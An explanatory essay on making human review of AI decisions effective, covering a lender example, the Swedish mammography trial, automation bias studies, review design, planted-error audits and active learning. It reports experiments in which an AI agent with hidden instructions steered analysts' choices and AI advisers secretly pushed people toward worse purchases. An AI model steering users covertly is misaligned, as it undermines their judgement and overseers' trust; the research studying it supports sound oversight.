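An audit needs a more careful check than an ordinary review. Reviewers who catch 60% of errors and object to 5% of correct decisions would find only 8 of the 13 errors and flag about 14 correct decisions as wrong. They would report 22 errors, a rate of over 7%, and most of those would be their own mistakes. The lender could, for instance, have two experienced officers check each case separately and let them phone the applicant. For approved loans, it can also wait to see who repays.

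At $60 per check, the audit costs $18,000 a month, and correcting 13 errors recovers only about $6,500 of that. The audit is still worth running because it shows whether the lender can safely leave the other 8,700 applications unreviewed. In this example it mostly can, because even a 7% error rate is only half the rate at which an ordinary review pays for itself.

The lender should then look at what the errors have in common. Suppose 30 of the 300 applicants had no current salary, and 6 of the 13 errors were among them. That 20% error rate would be high enough to send the whole group to an officer if it held up in a larger sample. With only 30 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 37%, and anyone who searches 13 errors for a pattern will probably find one. A sensible next step is to check another hundred or so applicants without a current salary before changing the rule.

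Audits are much less likely to catch rare faults. If a bug affects only 20 of the 9,000 applications, a random sample of 300 has about an even chance of missing it. When the lender knows in advance which rare mistakes would be disastrous, it should write a rule for those cases rather than rely on the audit to find them.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The best test of routing cases by risk score is the MASAI trial of breast cancer screening, which ran at four sites in south-west Sweden. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden, and the trial tested whether an AI system could be used to select which mammograms needed the second reader. It randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual two readers.

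*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, which made up 7.2% of the total. Radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8 and above, they could also turn on marks that highlighted suspicious areas, after first reading the images without them. When the software failed to analyse an examination, as happened for 342 women, two radiologists read it, as usual.

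The final results came out in January 2026, after two years of follow-up. The table combines them with the earlier figures.

| | AI-supported | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |
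| Share of these cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. This result is better than most experiments on people working with AI would lead one to expect.

Interval cancers, those diagnosed between screenings, matter most for judging the routing. They include cases where screening wrongly gave a woman the all-clear, so they are the closest medical equivalent to the lender's confident errors. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could easily be due to chance, since the plausible range runs from 35% fewer with AI to 18% more. That range met the trial's aim of showing that AI-supported screening was not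 more than 20% worse.

Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI-supported group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have been diagnosed within two years if screening had missed them. Finding them early may save lives, or some might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues think the extra detection was mostly useful, because many of the extra cancers were small invasive ones and the number of lowest-grade early cancers did not increase.

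The trial doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the routing. Removing second readers can't by itself reveal more cancers, so much of the benefit presumably came from the AI's marks and scores. Radiologists who know that a score is high may look harder. But they didn't simply obey the AI. Under the trial's rules, they were supposed to recall women in the extra-high-risk group, roughly the top 1%, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, and they recalled only 38.9% of that group.

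In MASAI, a radiologist read every mammogram, including those with a score of 1, so the trial also isn't evidence for letting software decide low-risk cases alone. A lender that followed this design would have one officer look at each application and two look at the riskiest ones, which is far more review than the invented lender can manage.

Another screening programme shouldn't expect the same 44% saving in radiologists' time. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of research up to 2025, lists reductions from 38% in one part of the UK to 63% in a Danish simulation, and notes that the saving depends on the threshold a programme chooses. If the Swedish programme had sent scores of 9 as well as 10 to two readers, it would have saved less time but might have found more of the 82 cancers that screening missed.

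## Setting up a review so that the person really judges

Sending the right applications to a reviewer helps only if the reviewer examines them. The invented lender gains $85,000 a month by reviewing its 1,000 least certain applications, assuming reviewers catch 60% of the software's errors. If they become careless and catch only 30%, the gain falls to $25,000, although the reviews still cost $20,000. The lender's ordinary reports would probably not show the change, because a reviewer who misses an error looks the same as one who agrees with the software for good reason.

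Reviewers often miss errors because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. Psychologists distinguish two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a loan officer overlooks a forged payslip that raised no alert. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice, as when an officer refuses the couple because the light is red, despite the severance agreement in the file.

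Reducing one kind of error can increase another. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested an AI system that withheld some of its predictions from clinicians. This reduced the harm from automation bias overall, but clinicians missed more of the conditions that patients had. They may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. A lender that hides uncertain recommendations should therefore tell the officer that the software is making no recommendation either way, rather than leave the box empty.

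### How often people follow wrong advice

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate what share of the cells in an image were tumour cells. The experts judged 20 images alone, then judged them again two weeks later with an AI system's estimates. In about 7% of cases, an expert who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer because of a wrong AI estimate. Earlier studies in other medical fields put this rate between 6% and 11%.

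The experts still did better overall with the AI than without it. Half of the images came with a time limit, which left the experts' answers further from the truth after a harmful switch but did not make such switches more frequent.

Rosbach and colleagues also discuss a way to measure how far advice moves someone:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

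If a pathologist first estimates 40%, the AI estimates 60% and the pathologist settles on 50%, the weight on the AI's estimate is 0.5. A weight of 0 means that the pathologist ignored the AI, and a weight of 1 means that they adopted its answer. In a related statistical model, the AI's estimate counted for nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate, and for more under time pressure. Averaging the two estimates is sensible when they are about equally good, but it does harm when the expert gives a bad estimate as much weight as a good one.

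How often people agree with a system is a poor measure of automation bias. Daish and colleagues used it in their parole experiment, but a careful reviewer will also agree with a system that is usually right. The pathology measure is better because it counts only cases where the person had the right answer and gave it up.

#### When disagreeing takes effort

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a much larger experiment on how people handle wrong suggestions. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), 2,784 people extracted greenhouse gas figures from ten tables in company reports. They started from suggestions presented as AI output, which the researchers had prepared by hand to include four types of error that language models make on such tables. Because experts had already worked out the correct figures, the researchers could tell whether a participant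 had fixed an error or let it through.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to eight versions of the task. People let more wrong suggestions through when rejecting one meant they had to supply the correction themselves. People who viewed AI favourably also missed more errors than sceptics did. The first result is stronger evidence of a cause, because researchers can't randomly assign attitudes. It is also more useful, because an organisation can change its forms more easily than its employees' opinions.

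#### Experts at their own jobs

People paid a small fee to extract figures have little reason to be careful. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online crowd workers who had no stake in the tasks. The bias was much weaker when experts did work that matched their real jobs, as they did in all four studies that found no bias. A loan officer who bears the consequences of a decision may therefore show less automation bias than laboratory studies suggest.

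Expertise still doesn't guarantee independent judgment. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes a study of 50 professional mammogram readers in which the six most skilled missed more of the difficult cancers when they used a computer aid. In another study, estate agents valued houses after seeing asking prices that researchers had altered. The prices swayed the agents as much as they swayed students, but the agents largely denied being influenced.

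### When neither option is wrong

A reviewer can also hand over a decision without letting any error through. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 practitioners of causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, to analyse data with an AI agent from Anthropic. An invented farming cooperative wanted to know whether to expand an advisory service for its members or end it. The analysts had to make four choices on the way to a recommendation, and each had two defensible options, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists:

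| Choice | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Changes over time in farms with and without the service | Productivity levels, with statistical adjustment |
| Which farms to cover | Those that enrolled | All members |
| How to weight farms | All equally | By how much they produce |

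A coin flip decided which option the agent would favour for each analyst and each choice. The agent had instructions, hidden from the analysts, to make the best honest case for that option. The analysts chose it 86% of the time, compared with an expected 50% if the agent had no influence.

The analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and more than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

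The agent had less influence on the final recommendation. The side it took on that question moved recommendations by 17 points, which could be chance (p = 0.069). But the earlier choices had already done much to shape the recommendation. The cooperative would expand the service only if it raised productivity by about 3% to 4%, and according to the Chinese outlet 新智元, in *现实版“思想钢印”！* (2026), each of the four choices could move the estimate by several percentage points. Herdağdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the service from the four coin flips alone, compared with 61% from always guessing the more common answer. They did not plan this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the 86%.

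#### What the 86% does and does not measure

An ordinary agent has no instructions to take a side, so it may push less hard, but it may still favor one. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the study, reports that an agent without such instructions settled on the same set of options in 91% of test runs.

KIberblick lists other limits. The study used one task with made-up data, and the analysts knew the methods but not the farming business. Almost a third had two years or less of experience in analysis. The researchers registered their plan publicly only after the first 17 participants had started. Nobody's money or farm depended on the answer, and an analyst who had to defend the recommendation to a real board might have argued more.

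Following the agent may also have been reasonable, since both options were defensible. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) that 6% of the analyses done with AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 55% of those done without it. But only 11 people worked without AI, and they had chosen to, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

I think the 86% is good evidence that an agent can settle choices its user appears to make, but poor evidence of how often this happens in offices. For example, if a lender's AI agent drafts a credit report and averages a self-employed applicant's income over three years instead of one, an officer who looks only for errors will find none. The officer's signature then shows that someone read the report, but not that anyone considered using one year of income.

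### Six choices in the design of a review

#### Whether the reviewer answers first

In 77% of the decisions in the farming study, the agent gave its view before the analyst had taken a position. One remedy is to have reviewers record their own view before they see the AI's. *Confirmation bias* (2025) used a simple form of this, in which people said whether they leaned towards answer A, B or neither, and then clicked a button to see the AI's answer. The "neither" option is useful because a reviewer who has to pick a side may feel obliged to defend a guess.

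Recording their own view first gives reviewers only modest protection against deferring to the AI. When analysts in the farming study had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, they switched 60% of the time. The pathologists had also written down their own estimates first, although two weeks earlier.

Answering first can make decisions worse, because people may stick to their first answer when it is wrong. In the study of medical diagnosis that Kahn described, doctors did best when ChatGPT gave the first opinion. Suppose that having the lender's reviewers answer first raises their catch rate on the 1,000 uncertain applications from 60% to 70%, but also raises their spoil rate from 5% to 10% and the cost of each review from $20 to $25. The gain per application is then $140 − $30 − $25 = $85, the same as before.

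The best reason to record a first view is that it shows how the AI influences reviewers. The lender can see how often they change a right answer to a wrong one, and how often the AI helps them correct a mistake. It can learn this from a random sample of applications without slowing down the rest. For judgement calls, such as whether ten months on severance pay is an acceptable risk, it makes sense to ask for a first view every time, because the lender can't check a payslip later to find out who was right.

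#### What the explanation is for

An AI's explanation can help a reviewer check a decision, but it can also supply a ready-made reason to agree, so it may not improve judgement as many organisations expect. In the farming study, the agent rarely gave reasons why a competent analyst might choose the other option, and in 39% of the decisions the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. In the experiments that Berger and colleagues re-examined, explanations were associated with worse results when people never learned whether they had been right.

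The most useful explanations point to something the reviewer can check. If the explanation is "Income set to zero because no salary arrived after 31 May", an officer knows which bank statement to open and what to ask the couple. "Weak financial profile" sounds like a conclusion and gives the officer nothing to check.

For judgement calls, Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents present the strongest case for each option, or ask for the user's view first. Their experiment tested neither idea, so a lender should try them in a pilot. Turner's own standard for an analysis is to be able to say why each choice fits the question and how the conclusion would change under the alternatives. An agent can easily do the second part by calculating the result both ways. The officer would then see that the self-employed applicant passes on a three-year average but fails on last year's income, and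 would know there is a decision to make.

A general warning, such as a notice at the bottom of the screen that AI can make mistakes, probably does little to keep an officer alert. Requarth describes an experiment in which people wrote essays on contested issues with biased autocomplete suggestions. Their opinions shifted towards the suggestions, and warning them beforehand made no difference.

#### How long each case gets

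In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts in computer science and psychology 20 minutes to look for mistakes in an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They were happier when they worked out where the AI was weak and focused on that, or on borderline grades.

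Longer reviews cost more, but the lender can work out what the extra time is worth. On the uncertain applications, where the software gets 40% of decisions wrong, each additional ten percentage points of catch rate is worth $20 per application. If a half-hour review costs $20, the lender could afford a full hour once the catch rate rose above 70%, as long as the spoil rate stayed the same.

The lender should also look at how long reviews take. If the documents for a typical application take ten minutes to read and an officer approves most applications in 40 seconds, the officer is not reading the documents. A long review doesn't show that the officer read them, because an application can stay open on the screen while the officer is away from the desk.

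#### Access to the evidence itself

A reviewer who sees only the AI's summary cannot find what the summary left out. The officer needs the payslips, the bank statements and a way to reach the applicant, and should see the documents before the recommendation where possible. This is the main protection against omission errors, where a reviewer misses a problem that the system never mentioned.

Links to sources help less if nobody checks whether the sources are any good. *The Human-in-the-Loop Illusion* (Heil, 2026) describes a workshop in which office workers checked that an answer from Microsoft's Copilot had sources, but not whether those sources were current. Nobody had updated them that year. A loan reviewer would make the same mistake by confirming that a payslip exists without noticing that it is from before the applicant lost the job. Reviewers would catch this with a short list of questions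 for each type of document, starting with its date.

#### Power to disagree, and the price of using it

Faas and colleagues draw on earlier work that sets four conditions for effective oversight. The reviewer must have the power to intervene and enough knowledge to recognise a problem. They must also have self-control, which an exhausted person lacks, and want to do the job properly. Many organisations grant the power on paper but make it hard to use. If reviewers can agree with one click but need to fill in a form, get a supervisor's approval and have an awkward conversation to disagree, most will disagree less often than they should.

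This complicates the advice to ask for a reason with every override. Reasons help the lender learn which overrides work, but the annotation experiment suggests that the extra effort will also discourage some good ones. The lender can narrow the gap in effort between overriding and agreeing by asking for equally short reasons on a random sample of agreements, and by letting an officer flag a doubtful decision with one click so that a colleague with more time can finish the review. It should also avoid setting targets for more or fewer overrides.

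#### A second reviewer

Suppose two officers separately review the same 1,000 uncertain applications, and an objection from either one changes the decision. Each catches 60% of the errors and wrongly changes 5% of the correct decisions. If their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch 84% of the errors but wrongly change almost 10% of the correct decisions.

| | One reviewer | Two independent reviewers | A second reviewer who only signs |
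|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 60% | 84% | 60% |
| Spoil rate | 5% | 9.75% | 5% |
| Cost of reviews | $20,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Monthly gain | $85,000 | $98,750 | $65,000 |

If the second officer changes correct decisions to wrong ones at the usual rate, the additional review prevents at least as many errors as it introduces only when that officer catches at least 43% of the errors the first one missed. Officers who work in the same office, took the same training and see the same software recommendation may well catch fewer. The second officer should therefore not see the first one's answer, and ideally should not see the software's either.

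Agreement between several people is weaker evidence when they all used the same AI. Heil reports an argument by Nicolai Foss, who writes about organisations, that if three departments recommend the same investment after consulting one system, they may merely share its premises. The 91% figure makes this a practical worry, because separate teams using the same agent could easily receive the same four choices and take their agreement as confirmation.

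### Attention and skill over time

A review that works in its first month can get worse over time. Four in ten decisions on the uncertain applications are wrong, so an officer who pays attention finds errors every day. But fewer than one in twenty of the 9,000 confident decisions are wrong, so an officer who approved them all without reading them would be right more than 95% of the time and would seldom see any sign of a mistake. As the software improves, errors become rarer and it becomes easier to fall into the habit of approving without reading.

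#### Approval fatigue

AI agents make the problem worse when they stop to ask permission. An agent might ask an employee to approve 150 actions a day, such as opening a file or sending a query, and propose one harmful action a month. Over 20 working days, the employee would see 3,000 requests and should approve all but one. After a week or two, many people would approve requests without reading them.

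Asking the employee to concentrate harder is unlikely to work for long. The organisation can instead remove most of the approval requests by letting the agent act freely where mistakes are easy to undo and blocking it from anything it doesn't need to access. It can then keep the requests for actions such as paying money, deleting records or writing to a customer. If that leaves three requests a day, the organisation can reasonably expect the employee to read them. Each request should state what will change, for whom and whether anyone can reverse it, because "Allow this command?" is hard to judge even for an attentive employee.

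#### Losing the skill to check

People may also lose the ability to do the work without help. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. It looked only at examinations doctors did without the AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these patients in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% in the three months after.

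The study was not randomized, so the drop of six points in a few months may reflect changes in the doctors' workload or in which patients they examined without AI once it was available. The drop is still large enough to take seriously. Patients were not necessarily worse off overall, since the AI may have found more growths in the examinations where doctors used it.

For a lender, this loss of skill would matter even when the software is working, because an officer who can no longer assess an application alone can't tell when the software has assessed it badly. It would matter too if the software failed. New staff may never acquire the skill. A simple precaution is to have each officer decide a few applications every week without seeing the software's output, and then learn how the software and a senior colleague decided them. The lender also learns how good its officers are on their own,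 which it needs to know anyway.

#### Reviewing code that AI wrote

Programmers reached this stage before most professions. On many software teams, a colleague has to review each pull request, or proposed change to the code, before it goes in. If AI doubles the number of changes and the hours for review stay the same, each change gets half as much review time on average.

Suppose a firm's developers use AI to double their output of pull requests, and the firm later reverts, or undoes, the same share of them as before. That would be encouraging, because much worse review should let through more changes that soon break something.

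But the share of reverted changes measures only part of a reviewer's job. If the firm made twice as many changes and reverted the same share, it would have twice as many to undo. Developers also revert a change only if somebody notices a fault and prefers undoing the change to repairing it, so the measure leaves out security holes that nobody has found and clumsy designs that will slow the team down next year. A firm in this position should also track security flaws, later repairs and the time colleagues need to understand the code.

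Reviewers can run code, which they can't do with a loan decision. Automatic tests can do much of the checking, leaving people more time to judge questions such as whether the change solves the right problem. But if the same AI writes both the code and the tests, it can build the same misunderstanding into both, so a person should at least decide what the tests have to prove.

### Measuring attention with planted errors

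Reviewers' opinions are a poor guide to whether a review works. In Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), 233 people consulted AI advisers about ordinary decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy. Two of the three advisers were secretly meant to steer people towards a worse option, and they raised the odds that people preferred that option by roughly five to eight times. At least three-quarters of participants still called those advisers helpful.

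A lender can measure reviewers' attention directly by putting decisions it knows are wrong into their queue. Suppose it plants 100 over four months and the reviewers catch 60. The true catch rate is probably between about 50% and 69%. That estimate is too rough to detect a drop from 60% to 55%, but good enough to detect the drop from 60% to 30% that would cost the lender $60,000 a month. At $20 a review, the test costs $2,000 in reviewers' time.

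The results are much less informative about individual officers. If one officer sees 20 of the planted errors and catches 12, that officer's true catch rate could be from about 39% to 78%. If a manager ranked officers on such numbers, the differences between them would mostly be due to chance.

The planted errors have to resemble real ones. Old applications that the software got wrong are a good source, with names and dates changed. An obvious error, such as an applicant aged 190, would make the reviewers look better than they are. Errors should also run in both directions, because a lender that plants only bad approvals will teach its officers to refuse people. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts student work with deliberately wrong marks, some too harsh and some too lenient.

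It should also add correct decisions with known outcomes. Otherwise an officer who objects to everything would get a perfect score, and the spoil rate would go unmeasured.

How many errors to plant depends on how common errors already are in the queue. Adding 25 a month to 1,000 uncertain applications raises the error rate only from 40% to about 41%. In a queue where only ten of 1,000 decisions are wrong, adding 25 would more than triple the error rate. Reviewers might then become more alert, which is welcome, but the measured catch rate would apply only while the lender kept planting errors.

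The lender should tell reviewers that the queue contains test cases, without saying which ones, and make sure that no test case can lead to a real payment or refusal. When the catch rate drops, the lender should first look at workload, the documents on the screen and the effort an override takes, since one person is unlikely to have caused a drop across the whole team. If the rate stays below 17.5% after that, reviewing even these uncertain applications costs the lender more than it saves.

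## Choosing which examples people label

A lender can also improve its software by having its officers label examples for the next version to learn from. In active learning, an algorithm picks those examples. The central idea, described in *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009), is that the algorithm can become more accurate with fewer labels if it chooses the examples.

### The cycle

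Suppose the lender wants a model that reads bank statements and predicts whether an experienced analyst would call the applicant's income dependable. It has 50,000 old applications, none with this label, and its analysts have time to label 1,500. McEwen, Zhang and Stowell (2026), in *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring*, describe the cycle for biologists who train models to recognise species in recordings and photographs. It works the same way for loans:

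1. Analysts label 500 random applications, which the lender sets aside as a test.
2. They label another 200 random applications, and developers train a first model on these.
3. The model scores all the unlabelled applications, known as the pool.
4. A selection rule picks a batch of 50 from the pool, and analysts label it.
5. Developers retrain the model on every label except those in the test, and return to step 3.
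6. The lender stops when results on the test stop improving, or after 16 batches, when the analysts' time runs out.

The test has to be a random sample. A selection rule mostly picks applications that are hard for the model, so testing on those would make the model look worse than it is on ordinary ones. McEwen and colleagues point out that labeling the test therefore uses expert hours that could go to labeling training examples, and that studies of active learning almost never count those hours. A small test is also imprecise. If the model gets 90% of the 500 test applications right, the margin of error is about 2.6 percentage points, so a one-point gain after a single batch could easily be luck.

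Romberg, Schröder and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP*, surveyed people who work on language technology and got details of 33 recent projects with human labellers. Of these projects, 39% stopped labelling because the budget ran out, and 30% stopped based on results from a held-out test.

Active learning and routing both often give people the cases where the model is least certain. Routing is meant to improve the decision on a live application, while active learning is meant to improve the model and can use applications that closed years ago. A large loan to the owner of a travelling circus should probably go to an officer, but labelling it would do little to improve the model if no other circus ever applies. A $300 loan to a courier who works for three delivery apps may not be worth a review, but labelling it could improve hundreds of later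 decisions if many couriers apply.

### Rules for picking examples

The most common rules pick the examples where the model is least certain. *D-CALM* (2023) gives three ways to measure this. If p₁ is the probability of the label that the model thinks most likely and p₂ that of the runner-up, the rules are:

- Least confidence: pick the example with the largest 1 − p₁.
- Margin: pick the example with the smallest p₁ − p₂.
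- Entropy: pick the example with the largest −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where the sum covers every possible label.

Entropy measured this way is in bits. With two possible labels, it runs from 0, when the model is certain, to 1, when it gives each label a 50% chance. Here are three applications from the lender's pool:

| Probability that income is dependable | 1 − p₁ | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.29 bits |
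| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.88 bits |
| 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 1.00 bits |

For the first application, the sum is −(0.95 × log₂ 0.95 + 0.05 × log₂ 0.05), or 0.07 + 0.22 = 0.29. The rules always agree when there are only two labels, so analysts start with the third application under any of them.

With three labels, margin and entropy can pick different examples. Suppose the model gives one application probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05, and another 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. Margin picks the first because its top two labels are nearly tied, while entropy picks the second because its probability is spread more evenly across all three labels.

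Another approach trains several models on the same labels and picks the examples on which they disagree. *Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning* (2025) uses vote entropy, which puts the share of models voting for each label into the entropy formula:

vote entropy = −Σ (votes for label y / number of models) × log₂ (votes for label y / number of models)

Vote entropy is 0.97 bits when five models split three to two, 0.72 when they split four to one, and 0 when they all agree. If all five models put the chance of dependable income at 0.52, they vote the same way and the application scores 0, even though each model is very unsure. This can be an advantage, because some applications really are toss-ups and another label won't change that. The models have to differ, since near-copies of one model distort the vote.

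Diversity rules ignore the model's predictions and look for examples unlike those that people have already labelled. A simple version describes each application as a list of numbers, x, and measures the distance between an unlabelled application u and a labelled one l:

d(u, l) = √Σ (xᵤⱼ − xₗⱼ)²

The sum covers every recorded feature j, such as income or age, once the features are on a common scale. The rule then picks the application farthest from its nearest labelled neighbour. *Diversity-Based Active Learning* (2026) points out that this distance gives every feature equal weight, however little it helps to predict the label.

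A lender would usually want to combine uncertainty and diversity, because the 50 most uncertain applications may all come from couriers with near-identical details. *D-CALM* first groups similar examples in the pool into clusters, then picks the most informative ones from each cluster.

### Adverts at Google

*Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) describes how Google trained models to spot adverts that break its policies. A language model first labels a huge number of adverts as, for instance, clickbait or harmless, working only from a written description. Software then clusters the adverts under each label separately. Where a clickbait cluster overlaps a harmless one, the software finds pairs of very similar adverts with different labels, and experts label those. If there are too many pairs, it favours those that cover more of the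 range of adverts.

Krause and Chang randomly split the experts' labels into training and test sets. They repeated the cycle until the model stopped improving, which took six rounds on a simpler task and five on a harder one.

#### Cohen's kappa

They measured success with Cohen's kappa, which shows how far two labellers agree beyond what chance would produce. If pₒ is the share of cases on which they agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

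κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Suppose two people each call 5% of adverts clickbait. If they picked those adverts at random, they would agree on 90.5% of all adverts (0.95² + 0.05²). If they actually agree on 95%, kappa is 0.045/0.095, or about 0.47, which means their agreement is less than halfway from chance to perfect. The two caseworkers who each approved 60 of 100 late claims and agreed on 52 would have a kappa of 0. Like any measure of agreement, kappa can't show who is right.

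#### What the expert labels achieved

| Agreement with experts (kappa) | Simpler task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Other experts | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Crowd workers | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Larger model, about 100,000 crowd labels | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Larger model, selected expert labels | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Smaller model, about 100,000 crowd labels | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Smaller model, selected expert labels | 0.25 | 0.13 |

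Training on expert labels took only about 400 labels for the simpler task and 250 for the harder one, plus about 250 and 150 for testing. The larger model improved a lot but stayed well short of the experts. The smaller model did about as well as before with a tiny fraction of the labels.

It is hard to say how much of this came from choosing the adverts well, because experts also replaced crowd workers and the share of rule-breaking adverts in the training data rose from about 5% to 40%. Krause and Chang did not test a model trained on a few hundred random adverts with expert labels. Such a model would probably have done badly, because fewer than 1% of adverts are clickbait, so 400 random ones would include about four at most. But sending experts a random sample of the adverts that the first model labelled as clickbait might have worked nearly as well as searching for confusing pairs. The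 test adverts also came from those pairs, so the scores show how well the models handle confusing adverts rather than ordinary ones.

### Searching documents in a lawsuit

Lawyers in a lawsuit often have to search hundreds of thousands of documents for every one that the other side is entitled to see. They judge a search mainly by its recall, the share of relevant documents that it finds. According to *From Process to Evidence* (2026), courts have accepted software-assisted review for over a decade because people can label a sample and measure how well the software did.

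*Evaluation of Machine-Learning Protocols for Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2014) compared ways to run such a search on eight sets of documents, using earlier reviewers' labels in place of a lawyer's. In continuous active learning, the lawyer labels 1,000 documents from a keyword search, and the model then selects the 1,000 it scores as most likely to be relevant. The lawyer labels these, the model learns from them, and the process repeats. This differs from the uncertainty rules because finding the relevant documents matters more to the lawyer than training a good model. Each label determines how that document is handled and helps train the model that selects the next batch.

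One set had 723,537 documents, of which 2,454 were relevant. To find 75% of the relevant documents, the lawyer had to read about 6,000 documents with continuous active learning, compared with 56,000 when the model learned from random documents. Training on the documents the model was most uncertain about took about 7,000, but only if the lawyer stopped training at the best point, which could be identified only in hindsight. Continuous active learning required less reading than random training on all eight sets. The smallest difference was 4,000 documents compared with 7,000, and the largest was 6,000 compared with 99,000.

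A newer comparison seemed to show that lawyers' labels were no longer necessary. The law firm Redgrave LLP tested a generative AI tool against a review team that used active learning on about 45,000 documents from the opioid industry. Cameron reports in *Gen AI TAR* that the AI found 88% of the relevant documents and took 18 hours of one lawyer's time. The team of 24 found 64% and took 1,123 hours.

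Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed the data and traced the gap to the reviewers. An expert had found 73 relevant documents in a random sample of 1,000. The active-learning search showed the team about 71 of these, and the team rejected about 24. The team did not review the AI's results. If it had, the AI's recall would have been 59.5%. However, the search was not efficient, because the team read 34,409 documents, about three-quarters of the collection.

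Cormack and Grossman then trained another active-learning method on only 2,000 of the team's labels, and it did about as well as the AI tool. They developed the method themselves and this was a single case, so others need to test the result. Still, it suggests that a method trained on a modest number of human labels can compete with a language model.

### Where active learning goes wrong

A poor choice of first examples can ruin the search. On one of the eight sets from 2014, Cormack and Grossman started with 1,000 random documents instead of a keyword search. Only two were relevant, and to reach 75% recall the lawyer would have had to read 637,000 documents instead of 6,000. *Minimum-Margin Active Learning* (2019) explains a similar failure of the margin rule. If the first model puts the line between the labels in the wrong place, the rule keeps picking examples near that line and can miss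 large areas that matter.

Random selection may be better when few examples have been labeled. *Active Learning for Deep Learning-Based Hemodynamic Parameter Estimation* (2025) found that random selection gave the largest improvement with 4 to 32 training examples, while active selection did better with 64 and 128. A lender can avoid the worst early results by including known examples of every important type, or by starting with a model already trained on a lot of similar data.

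*A Survey on Data Collection for Machine Learning* (2018) warns that uncertainty and committee rules score each example separately, so they may waste labels on outliers that resemble nothing else. An application with the income entered in the wrong currency could be the most uncertain in the pool and still teach the model nothing useful. A diversity rule that looks for the farthest example is at least as likely to pick it.

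Experts make mistakes too, and the selection rules tend to give them the cases where mistakes are most likely. Users of active learning told Romberg and colleagues that hard cases were their most common obstacle. A wrong label adds an error to the model's training data and also distorts which examples are picked next. Cameron says this happened in the Redgrave review, where documents that the team wrongly rejected were used as training data. The team's own quality check covered only documents it had set aside, and the result was 100% recall.

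Having two analysts label each difficult case would reduce such errors but halve the number of cases they could cover. A second label isn't always necessary, because a model can average out scattered mistakes, though not mistakes that all the analysts share. The model trained on 2,000 of the team's labels agreed with the expert slightly more than the team did.

A correct label can also look like a mistake when the model lacks the information behind it. An analyst who has read the severance agreement will call the couple's income dependable, but the model has only the bank statements, which don't explain that label. The model may stay uncertain about similar applicants, so the rule keeps sending them to analysts, whose labels still don't help. To fix this, the lender has to give the model the missing document.

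Labels collected to improve one model may also be less useful for training another. If the lender switches to a different kind of model in two years, the 800 applications that the old model was unsure about may not be the most useful ones for training the new model. Respondents to the survey by Romberg and colleagues gave this as one reason active learning had disappointed them. The labels on the 700 randomly chosen applications should remain useful, so recording how each application was chosen will help.

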